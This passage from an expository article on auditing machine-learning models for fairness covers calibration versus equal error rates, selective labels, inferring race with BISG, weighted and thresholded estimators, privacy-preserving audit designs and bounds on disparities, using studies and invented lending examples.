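To get this result, the lender must give 60% of group B a flat score of 10%. The model stays calibrated, but the gap between the two groups' responders grows from 13 points to 40. On COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues found that even this was impossible, because matching the false positives would have required predictions for White defendants worse than giving everyone the base rate.

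Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much inequality remains when a model is only partly fair. For any model that is calibrated on the whole population,

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \bigl[P(A \mid Y=1) - P(A \mid Y=0)\bigr].$$

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the two differences in average scores. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' observed rates at the same score. MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. The bracket is group A's share of the people who act minus its share of those who do not. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only convert one kind of unfairness into another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. In the invented example, flattening group B's scores increases the total by 25%. Because errors in opposite directions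 cancel out, the total can be small even when the individual errors are large.

Relaxing calibration does not necessarily resolve its conflict with equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

### A calibrated way to discriminate

A lender can also create unequal errors by ignoring information that would make its scores more accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by zip code alone. If Black and White applicants within each zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can then turn down nearly all Black applicants if they live in zip codes with higher default rates. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole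 neighbourhoods.

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from East and 1,000 from West. Members of group A submit 800 of the East applications and 200 of the West applications, and members of group B submit the rest. Applicants with steady incomes default 5% of the time, and those with irregular incomes 30%. In both groups, 80% of applicants in East and 60% in West have steady incomes. The default rate is therefore 10% in East and 15% in West for both groups.

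The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 12%. With a model that uses only the neighbourhood, the lender accepts everyone in East and refuses everyone in West. With a model that uses income, the lender accepts everyone with a steady income and refuses everyone else. Both models are exactly calibrated in both groups.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
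| Applicants who would repay | 890 | 860 |
| Of these, refused by the neighbourhood model | 170 (19%) | 680 (79%) |
| Of these, refused by the income model | 168 (19%) | 252 (29%) |

The percentages are false positive rates, because the models predict default. The gap between the groups is 60 percentage points with the neighbourhood model and 10 with the income model. The neighbourhood model is also worse for the lender, which makes 1,000 loans with it, of which 100 default, compared with 1,400 loans and 70 defaults with the income model. A lender that uses the neighbourhood model anyway may be prejudiced or just careless. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced designers who leave out important predictors can cause similar harm.

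An auditor who has only scores, outcomes and group labels would find nothing wrong with the neighbourhood model's calibration. Checking calibration by income, as multicalibration would require, shows that applicants in West with steady incomes have a score of 15% but a default rate of 5%. The auditor can run this check without knowing anyone's race, but only if the lender recorded income.

### Calibrated to the wrong outcome

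A calibration check compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which may be poor measures of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that patients with high costs have the greatest health needs.

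The researchers compared the scores with costs and illness for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The model was well calibrated for costs, which at the median score averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But it was not well calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

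The two results differ because care for the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

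To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model probably could not reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

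The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a replacement that combined predictions of cost and health.

This kind of bias is difficult to find because, as *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out, observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased records. Comparing several outcomes can help, as it did for Obermeyer and colleagues. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a sample of only 1,024 of these patients to test a method for choosing between outcomes. However, the sample was balanced by race, so the method still required group labels.

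Behavioural data can measure an outcome less accurately for one group than for another. Suppose a model predicts a 2% click rate for two groups, and both click at exactly that rate. If accidental taps make up a quarter of the clicks in the first group and half in the second, users are actually interested only 1.5% and 1% of the time. The model is calibrated on clicks but overestimates interest by 0.5 percentage points in the first group and 1 percentage point in the second.

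### People who never saw the ad

Sometimes the outcome is missing altogether, as it is for loan applicants a bank refuses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned for trial.

In advertising, the log may appear complete when it is not. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) writes a click as

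$$C = E \cdot R,$$

where $E$ is 1 if the user saw the item and 0 if not, and $R$ is its relevance to the user. People who never saw the ad have $C = 0$ however interested they are. An auditor who counts them as uninterested will record the model's missed customers as correct predictions.

Purchases after a click go through this filter twice. *On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) describes a public dataset in which users clicked on 3.85% of the items they saw, and 0.55% of those clicks led to a conversion. That is about one conversion for every 4,700 items shown.

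If the lender in the first section had not run a trial, it would have sent the offer only to people the model flagged. It would have seen 150 of 230 people respond in group A and 60 of 150 in group B. These figures give the model's precision in each group, but the base rate and both error rates also depend on people who never received the offer. Group B's false negative rate would be 40% if the model missed 40 responders and 14% if it missed 10, and the lender's log would be identical in both cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that such data do not determine these error rates without further assumptions.

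An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this approach and calls it naive to measure the gap only among accepted people. But a second model trained only on accepted people will be wrong about refused people who behave differently from them despite having the same recorded inputs. It may also be less accurate for one group, which would distort the gap the auditor wants to measure.

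Selection can make a calibrated model miscalibrated, as Somani and colleagues found at Microsoft. Conversely, good calibration among people who saw an ad is weak evidence of good calibration among those who didn't.

Showing the offer to a random sample of unflagged people avoids these assumptions, but the sample must be large. In the invented lender's group A, 50 of the 770 unflagged people would respond, so a random sample of 77 would include only about five responders.

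### Do unequal errors matter if the scores are right?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates reflect the groups more than the quality of the decisions. In their view, a fair lender or judge applies the same cut-off to everyone, based on the best available estimate of risk. Error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the cut-off, which differs between groups. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. A group with more high-risk members will have more people above any cut-off, including more who would not have reoffended.

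Their argument also applies to false negatives. Groups with lower base rates usually have lower scores, so a larger share of their responders fall below a shared cut-off. A lower base rate does not by itself raise the false negative rate.

They also show that a group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being better off. If police start arresting many more low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts release them before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. In another exercise, the researchers deliberately made the risk scores of Black defendants less accurate, and the false positive rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than chance. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

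Those on the other side focus on the people wrongly rated high-risk, who, in the words of Kleinberg and colleagues, "have done nothing to warrant" their higher scores. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives every high-risk defendant the same longer sentence. Under this rule, the groups' average sentences for people who would not reoffend differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain that gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

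*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) rejects calibration as a standard of fairness on ethical grounds and favours equal error rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) challenges the common claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, so a score calibrated by race may still be wrong for, say, older women of one race.

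Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that a gap in error rates does not prove misconduct. The invented income model has a 10-point gap even though it uses everything the lender knows. But as they acknowledge, their defence of unequal errors holds only if the scores use the available information well and the records measure the right outcome. The neighbourhood model fails the first condition, and about 50 points of its 60-point gap are avoidable. An outside auditor can rarely verify either condition, so a large gap is a good reason to investigate.

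The creditworthy applicants whom the income model refuses are still worse off, whatever the cause. Better information about them would help without making anyone else's predictions worse. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues recommend more data or better inputs for Black defendants. This approach is also consistent with Elzayn and Goldin's identity, in which greater accuracy reduces total unfairness.

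### What an auditor can infer from a calibration check

If a model passes a calibration check in every group, people with the same score acted at about the same recorded rate, whatever their group. This is useful to know because decision-makers would have a reason to treat groups differently if the same score meant different things for each. But passing the check is not evidence of equal errors. If base rates differ between groups and the predictions are imperfect, calibration implies that the groups' average scores differ among people who acted, among people who did not, or both.

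An auditor without group labels can check calibration only within segments, which establishes even less. The first section's district-only model would pass this check, even though it predicted 19% for the northern district, nearly double the true rate of 10% for group B.

A failed calibration check is better evidence of a fault in the model. Once the auditor has ruled out chance, late conversions and selection, they can use it to identify people whose scores are wrong. COMPAS failed a calibration check for sex. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who treated men and women with that score alike would have been too harsh on the women.

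A failed calibration check does not show that error rates are unequal, because equalising them may require a miscalibrated model. When Pleiss and colleagues equalised both error rates for men and women in a model that predicts income, its predictions for women were no longer calibrated. An auditor has to measure the gap in error rates directly, using either group labels or estimates of group membership.

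## Estimating disparities from inferred group membership

A lender that does not know its customers' race usually knows their names and addresses, which both carry information about race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines the two to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. An auditor can then estimate each group's error rates without knowing anyone's race. But even if the probabilities are correct, the estimated gap between groups can be wrong, and one common way of using them can produce an estimate more than twice the true gap.

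### How BISG works

BISG relies on two tables from the US census. One gives the racial mix of the people who have each common surname. The other counts the members of each race in each small area. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the auditor first multiplies two shares for each race $r$:

$$w_r=P(r\mid s)\times P(g\mid r).$$

Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to race $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of all people of race $r$ who live in area $g$. The probability that the person belongs to race $r$ is $w_r$ divided by the sum of these products for all the races. The usual version has six categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

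Suppose an invented country has 80 million people in group A and 20 million in group B. Of the people with a certain surname, 30% belong to A and 70% to B. A customer with this surname lives in an area with 800 members of each group, which is 1 in 100,000 of group A and 4 in 100,000 of group B. The probability that the customer belongs to group B is then

$$\frac{0.7\times 4}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 4}=\frac{2.8}{3.1}\approx 90\%.$$

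This is higher than both the 70% based on surname alone and the 50% based on area alone. Group B makes up only a fifth of the country, so living in an area that is half B is evidence of belonging to B.

Bayes' rule requires the share of group B members with this surname who live in the area. BISG instead uses the share of all group B members who live there. The two are equal only if surname and area are independent given race, meaning that people of the same race are spread across areas in the same way whatever their surname. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, explain that this assumption can fail because the racial categories are broad. The census puts people of Indian, Korean and Chinese descent in one Asian category, but an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern United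 States and to have a high income. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects for some of this by adding counts of surnames by area from state voter files.

BISG also assumes that the census tables describe the people under audit, which is as doubtful here as in comparisons of districts. McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national racial shares with those of the customers, if the auditor knows them. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains that for a surname outside the census list, BISG typically falls back on the racial mix of the whole population. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the list omits many minority surnames because few people have them. The fallback will tend to overstate the probability that people with these surnames belong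 to the majority.

A common extension, BIFSG, adds first names by multiplying each race's product, $w_r$, by $P(f\mid r)$, the share of people of race $r$ who have first name $f$. It assumes that first name, surname and area are mutually independent given race. Where no country-wide table of names by race exists, *ℓBISG* (2026) instead uses lists of names associated with each group, and its tests include one on religious sects in Lebanon.

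Auditors can infer sex from first names, using records such as the US Social Security Administration's list of baby names. The right list depends on where the customers come from. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* gives the example of "Juan", a man's name in Spanish that is also the romanised form of a character common in Chinese women's names. Auditors can also roughly estimate age from first names, because names go in and out of fashion, and a date such as the year someone left school can narrow the range.

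### Thresholding and weighting

An auditor can use these probabilities to compare groups with the thresholded estimator, which assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, then treats the assigned labels as real. Someone with a 61% probability of being Black counts as Black at a cut-off of 50% but is excluded from the audit at a cut-off of 80%.

The weighted estimator keeps everyone and splits each person between the groups. A customer with a 61% probability of being Black counts as 0.61 of a Black customer. If $p_i(a)$ is person $i$'s probability of belonging to group $a$, and $D_i$ is 1 if the lender approves the person's loan and 0 if not, the estimated approval rate for the group is

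$$\hat\mu_W(a)=\frac{\sum_i p_i(a)\,D_i}{\sum_i p_i(a)}.$$

The choice became a practical matter after the CFPB used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a large car lender. Critics objected that such estimates exaggerated disparities, and some empirical studies had found the same. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) sought to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using two imaginary lending policies in a town with a high-income and a low-income neighbourhood, where neighbourhood is the only proxy for race.

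| Applicants | Number | Approved under first policy | Approved under second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high-income area | 70 | 100% | 70% |
| Group B, high-income area | 30 | 100% | 80% |
| Group A, low-income area | 30 | 0% | 20% |
| Group B, low-income area | 70 | 0% | 30% |

The first policy approves everyone in the high-income area and nobody else. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the thresholded estimator labels everyone in the high-income area as A and everyone in the low-income area as B. It counts 30 approved members of B as members of A, and 30 refused members of A as members of B. The estimated approval rates are therefore 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points.

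The weighted estimator counts each resident of the high-income area as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and does the reverse in the low-income area. This gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%.

Under the second policy, group B does slightly better than group A within each neighbourhood but still does worse overall, because most of its members live in the low-income area. The true rates are 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. Thresholding gives 73% and 27%, or 46 points. Chen and colleagues do not report a weighted estimate for this policy, but their figures imply one:

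$$(0.7\times 73\%+0.3\times 27\%)-(0.3\times 73\%+0.7\times 27\%)=59.2\%-40.8\%=18.4\text{ points}.$$

Under the first policy, thresholding misestimates the disparity because approval rates differ between neighbourhoods. Under the second policy, differences within each neighbourhood also contribute to the error. The two kinds of difference can partly cancel when they have opposite effects, so the direction of the error is hard to predict, and it can change with the cut-off. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a cut-off of 75% also excluded everyone who lived in a neighbourhood with equal numbers of both groups.

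Real mislabelling can follow the same pattern as the first policy. *STRATA* (2025) cites evidence that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. If these people are also the most likely to get loans, the approval rate for those still labelled as minorities will be too low. Using the labels in a regression does not solve the problem, because *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* shows that each group's estimated effect is then a mixture of the true effects of several groups.

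### When weighting overstates or understates the gap

The weighted estimator is easier to reason about because its error has a single source. Let $A$ be a person's true group and $Z$ the proxy variables, such as surname and area. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the error in group $a$'s estimated approval rate approaches

$$\hat\mu_W(a)-\mu(a)\;\to\;-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=a\},\,D\mid Z)\bigr]}{P(A=a)}.$$

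The covariance measures whether members of the group are approved more or less often than other people with the same proxy values. Under the second policy, it is $0.7\times0.3\times(0.7-0.8)=-0.021$ for group A in the high-income area, and the same in the low-income area. Dividing by group A's share of the population (0.5) and reversing the sign gives an overestimate of 4.2 points, so the estimate is 59.2% when the true rate is 55%.

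The weighted estimator assumes that people with the same surname and address have the same approval rate whatever their race. If members of the disadvantaged group are approved less often than neighbours with the same surname, weighting understates the gap. If they are approved more often, as under the second policy, weighting overstates it. Understatement is probably more common, since race can affect income, wealth and treatment in ways that surname and address do not capture. Chen and colleagues found that weighting understated the gap for Black and Hispanic applicants in American mortgage data, while thresholding overstated it.

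When area is the only proxy, the assumption is the same as in the neighbourhood model that Freedman and colleagues used in the Los Angeles voting case. Adding surnames weakens the assumption somewhat, because it then has to hold only among neighbours who share a surname.

### From approval rates to error rates

An approval rate covers everyone in a group, but a false negative rate covers only the people who acted. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, write the weighted version as

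$$\widehat{\text{FNR}}_W(a)=\frac{\sum_i p_i(a)\,Y_i\,(1-\hat Y_i)}{\sum_i p_i(a)\,Y_i},$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the person acts and $\hat Y_i$ is 1 if the model flags the person. Chen and colleagues' formula for the error does not carry over, because the denominator now depends on who acted as well as on the group probabilities.

The calculation also requires group membership probabilities for the people in an area who responded, whereas BISG estimates them for everyone who lives there. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) explicitly defines the probability as conditional on the event that the error rate concerns, such as responding to an offer.

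For example, the hypothetical lender's district-only model flags everyone in the north, where 90% of users belong to group A, and nobody in the south, where 10% do. Group A members respond more often than other users, so they make up 95% of responders in the north and 18% in the south.

| Invented example: district-only model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share flagged | 90% | 10% |
| Weighted estimate of share flagged | 90% | 10% |
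| True false negative rate | 10% | 90% |
| Weighted estimate, using shares of users | 6% | 84% |
| Weighted estimate, using shares of responders | 10% | 90% |

The estimated share flagged is exact because the model's decision depends only on the district, which is also the proxy. Everyone with the same proxy value gets the same decision, so the covariance in Chen and colleagues' formula is zero. An auditor could get an exact estimate for any model by building a proxy from all the model's inputs, if the group membership probabilities were correct. Ordinary BISG omits some of the inputs that most models use, such as income or past purchases.

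Even a proxy that contains all the model's inputs can give incorrect error rates, because it does not determine what people do. In the example, users in the same district respond at different rates depending on their group, so the shares of users give the correct share flagged but incorrect false negative rates. The shares would be enough to estimate error rates only if people with the same proxy values were equally likely to respond whatever their group.

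An auditor can convert group probabilities among all users into group probabilities among responders by multiplying each group's share of users by its base rate, then dividing by the total. In the north, the products are $0.9\times20\%=18\%$ for group A and $0.1\times10\%=1\%$ for group B, so group A makes up 18/19, or about 95%, of responders. This requires knowing the base rates, which is difficult. Published figures may help, as they did in Wastvedt and colleagues' audit of a model that predicts osteoporosis. Elzayn and colleagues suggest collecting true group labels for a small sample and using a regression to adjust the inferred probabilities to match. For a false negative rate, that sample should consist of responders.

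Using responders' probabilities is necessary in general, but often far from sufficient. In the second section's less segregated districts, 80% of users in North and 20% in South belonged to group A, and the model missed 25% of group A's responders and 40% of group B's in both districts. Weighting by shares of users gives estimated false negative rates of 27.9% for group A and 32.7% for group B. Weighting by shares of responders gives 28.3% and 33.3%, which is still a gap of only 5 points when the true gap is 15.

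Elzayn and colleagues give a formula for what is missing. If $M$ is 1 for a missed responder and 0 for a flagged one, $B$ is 1 for a member of group B and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the probability of belonging to group B given the proxy and a response, then

$$\text{weighted gap}=\text{true gap}-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(M,B\mid b,\,Y=1)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(B\mid Y=1)}.$$

In the invented districts, the last term is 10 points because the model misses group B's responders more often than group A's within each district.

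Wastvedt and colleagues express the error in a form that is easier to check against a labelled sample. They compare a group's average inferred probability with its true share, both among missed responders and among flagged ones. Using shares of users as the probabilities, the invented auditor overstates group B's share by 3.6 percentage points among missed responders and by 13.7 points among flagged ones. The estimate therefore assigns to group B many correctly flagged responders who belong to group A, which makes group B's false negative rate look too low.

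### Using surnames to separate the groups

McCartan and colleagues propose a different assumption, which lets race affect the outcome directly. They assume that surname does not help to predict the outcome among people who share the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. Analysts can then use differences in outcomes between surnames to estimate differences between races.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 90% of the responders with one surname in an area belong to group B, compared with 20% of those with another surname. The model misses 38.5% of responders with the first surname and 28% of those with the second. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the groups' false negative rates, then

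$$0.1\,m_A+0.9\,m_B=38.5\%,\qquad 0.8\,m_A+0.2\,m_B=28\%.$$

The solution is 25% for group A and 40% for group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the two surnames had equal numbers of responders, the weighted estimator would give 29.2% and 36.6%, a gap of 7.4 points, which is about half the true gap.

The calculation resembles Goodman's regression but uses surnames instead of districts. It compares people in the same place, so differences between places cannot be mistaken for differences between groups. Having many surnames helps because each provides another comparison. In a test on voters in North Carolina, McCartan and colleagues' full method removed most of the weighted estimator's error.

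The assumption fails if the model or a loan officer responds to the surname itself. It can also fail because the racial categories are broad, which is a problem for BISG too. If Asian Americans named Gupta have higher incomes than other Asian Americans, a model that uses income may make different errors about them, and the method would wrongly attribute part of that difference to race. To address this, McCartan and colleagues suggest using data on how names relate to narrower ethnic groups.

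### A good proxy need not be an accurate one

A proxy that guesses people's groups as accurately as possible can still give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between those groups. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) proves that the estimated gap can be 100 points when the true gap is zero.

A proxy for group membership can be right for 95% of users and still produce a large gap in miss rates where none exists. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 users, and its model flags everyone who uses its app and nobody who uses its website. Among the 900 users who would not respond, the 450 on the app all belong to group A and the 450 on the website all belong to group B. Among the 100 responders, each service has 25 users from each group. Guessing that app users belong to A and website users to B is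 therefore right for 950 people. The model misses half of the responders in each group, so the true gap in miss rates is zero. But the proxy labels every flagged responder as A and every missed responder as B, which produces a gap of 100 percentage points. Weighting users by their probability of belonging to each group reduces the gap only to 90 points.

The proxy fails because its few mistakes are concentrated among the responders, the only people who count towards the false negative rate. Its 95% accuracy mostly reflects non-responders, who don't affect that rate.

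How a proxy's mistakes are divided between groups also affects the estimated gap. Suppose half of the responders belong to each group, the true gap is 15 points, and the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes within each group. Under Awasthi and colleagues' formulas, a proxy that mislabels 20% of each group gives an estimated gap of 9 points, while one that mislabels nobody in group A but 40% of group B gives 10.7 points. Both proxies are 80% accurate, but the second gives a closer estimate because everyone it labels as B belongs to B.

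Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, replace accuracy with a requirement that fits the purpose. They apply multiaccuracy, which earlier described predictions of clicks, to predictions of group membership. The proxy's average must match a group's true share among the people about whom a model makes mistakes, even if the proxy says little about any one of them. For overall error rates, the requirement for a group $k$ is

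$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[z_k\,\mathbf{1}\{h(X)\ne Y\}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[z_k]}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat z_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(X)\ne Y\}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat z_k(X)]}\quad\text{for every model } h \text{ in a chosen class},$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and $\hat z_k(X)$ is the proxy. The left side is the group's true error rate and the right side is its weighted estimate. A similar condition covers false positive and false negative rates.

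In the first section's table, group B accounted for 40 of the 90 missed responders and 60 of the 210 flagged responders. Suppose a proxy gives every missed responder a 44.4% probability of belonging to group B and every flagged responder a 28.6% probability. Both probabilities are below 50%, so the proxy could not identify any member of group B. Yet the weighted estimates of the miss rate would be exactly right, at 25% for group A and 40% for group B.

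In Diana and colleagues' design, one party has a dataset with true group labels and trains a proxy to predict them as well as possible, subject to the condition above. It then passes the proxy to other parties, which can train or audit their own models without seeing the labels. A model's errors can be identified only after people have acted, so the first party also needs examples of the outcomes that later models will predict, or assumptions about what those outcomes look like.

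This could suit a regulator or a large company that has many models to audit and labels for some people. It is little use to an auditor with no labels. The guarantee covers only the chosen class of models, and there is no reason to expect it to hold if the company's customers differ from the people in the training data.

### Objections to inferring race or sex

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate* argues that predicting someone's gender is always to some degree illegitimate, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. A wrong prediction misgenders the person, which is especially harmful to transgender people. Even a correct prediction treats gender as readable by an outsider from a name or a face. Systems that allow only "man" and "woman" also leave out nonbinary people. The paper focuses on gender but notes that many of its arguments may apply to race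 and age.

Inferring race for an audit also carries a practical danger, because the company can then infer it for other purposes. The same paper points out that BISG, which researchers developed to study health disparities, could be used to target advertisements. Awasthi and colleagues give a similar warning about tools built only for internal checks.

The paper replies that an illegitimate inference can still produce a valid measurement. If a recruiter discriminates after reading a woman's name on a CV, the discrimination depends on how the recruiter perceives the name, which an auditor can study without claiming to know the applicant's identity. This defence seems weaker for a click model that does not take names as input, because no one forms an impression that the auditor could measure. The paper also concedes that inference is unsuitable for measuring discrimination against transgender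 and nonbinary people as such.

One position would allow auditors to infer group membership, because undetected discrimination is also harmful, but only when the audit brings a real benefit that no reasonable alternative could achieve. Auditors should report only group totals and use the membership probabilities directly instead of assigning each person a label. Weighting is therefore preferable to thresholding on ethical as well as statistical grounds.

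Less accurate proxies may offer more privacy while still allowing a useful audit. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, show that using proxies directly can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. They offer a correction that needs only three suitable proxies, all of which can be inaccurate.

### Encryption and separate custody

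LinkedIn has published a detailed design for keeping inferred race away from teams that could misuse it. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* that only about 6% of the company's American members had stated their race or ethnicity in its survey, and that those who answered were not representative. LinkedIn decided against inferring race from members' group affiliations because it did not want to assign a race to anyone, and chose instead to combine BISG with the survey answers.

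The design divides the data between a testing team, which has the race probabilities, and a product team, which has the model's results. A test works as follows:

1. The testing team computes BISG probabilities and adds the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of the answers to another category. Nobody who sees an answer can then be sure that it is the member's own.
2. It lowers very high probabilities, by default to below 82.5%, so that no member has a near-certain race and survey answers do not stand out from BISG estimates.
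3. Both teams encrypt their member identifiers, and each then encrypts the other's. The order of encryption makes no difference to the result, so they can match the two datasets without revealing who is in them.
4. The product team encrypts the model's results with a method that allows addition without decryption. The testing team multiplies the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up.
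5. The product team decrypts only the total for each racial group. LinkedIn keeps these totals and deletes the data on individual members.

Weighting makes the fourth step possible because the estimate is a sum of results, each multiplied by a probability. LinkedIn also requires a minimum number of records and approval for each new test. It does not let a product team repeat a test with only a few people changed, because doing so could reveal those people's data. Members can opt out.

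The first two steps, changing survey answers and lowering high probabilities, both blur the difference between groups, so they will tend to shrink a measured gap slightly. The paper's formula for the false positive rate is a more important problem for an error-rate audit. It divides by everyone in a group instead of only those who did not act, so the result also depends on the group's base rate unless the product team first removes the people who acted.

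Other companies use outside partners. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, Airbnb has a research partner estimate the race others would perceive a guest to be, and processes the data so that guests are hard to single out. Meta uses BISG to measure and adjust who sees certain advertisements. Outside organisations help it collect encrypted survey answers, and it adds random noise to the totals.

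These safeguards reduce the risk that an employee will look up someone's inferred race or use it to target them. They do not address the objection that a company should not guess people's race or sex at all. Letting people opt out partly addresses this objection, but it can distort the audit in the same way as relying on voluntary answers.

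## What can be proved when group labels stay missing

The weighted and thresholded estimators each give a single figure, which is right only if some assumption about people with the same name or address holds. An auditor who cannot defend such an assumption can instead calculate bounds, the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. Bounds are much harder to dispute than a single estimate, but they are often too wide to be useful, especially when the predicted action is rare.

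### Two datasets that cannot be joined

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two datasets. The company's data contain each user's proxy values (such as surname and district), the model's decision and what the user did. A second dataset, such as a census, contains proxy values and group membership. Neither dataset records both a person's group and the model's decision about that person.

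A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind the auditor has would determine it exactly. Error-rate gaps between groups are usually not identifiable when group labels are missing. In the invented northern district, the model missed 48 of 180 responders, and 20 of the 180 belonged to group B. Any number of missed group B responders from 0 to 20 fits these totals. Data on more users would make the totals more precise but would not show which number is correct.

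Kallus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears only in extreme cases, when people with the same proxy values either all belong to the same group or all behave the same way and get the same decision.

For any proxy and any imperfect model, Awasthi and colleagues construct two populations that look identical to the auditor. In the first, flagged and missed responders have the same mix of groups, so the gap is zero. In the second, all the flagged responders belong to one group and all the missed responders to the other, so the gap is 100 percentage points.

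Rankings, such as a list of job candidates, have the same problem. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, consider a proxy that labels everyone in the top half of a ranking as one group and the bottom half as the other. The ranking is as unfair as possible if these labels are correct, but it may be perfectly fair if they are unrelated to people's true groups.

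### Bounds for the two districts

The sociologists Duncan and Davis published the method of bounds in 1953. It uses only the totals in each area and the fact that a group cannot have fewer than zero misses or more misses than members. If an area has $m$ missed responders, of whom an unknown number $k$ belong to group B, and it has $a$ responders from group A and $b$ from group B, then

$$\max(0,\ m-a)\ \le\ k\ \le\ \min(m,\ b).$$

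The auditor works out these limits in each area and adds them up.

| Invented example | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A responders | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Group B responders | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Missed responders | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Fewest misses that could belong to group B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most misses that could belong to group B | 20 | 42 | 62 |

In South, at least two of the missed responders must belong to group B, because group A has only 40 responders there and the model missed 42. Group B's false negative rate is therefore between 2% and 62%. Group A accounts for the remaining misses, so its rate falls from 44% to 14% as group B's rises from 2% to 62%. Group B's rate minus group A's is therefore between −42 and +48 percentage points.

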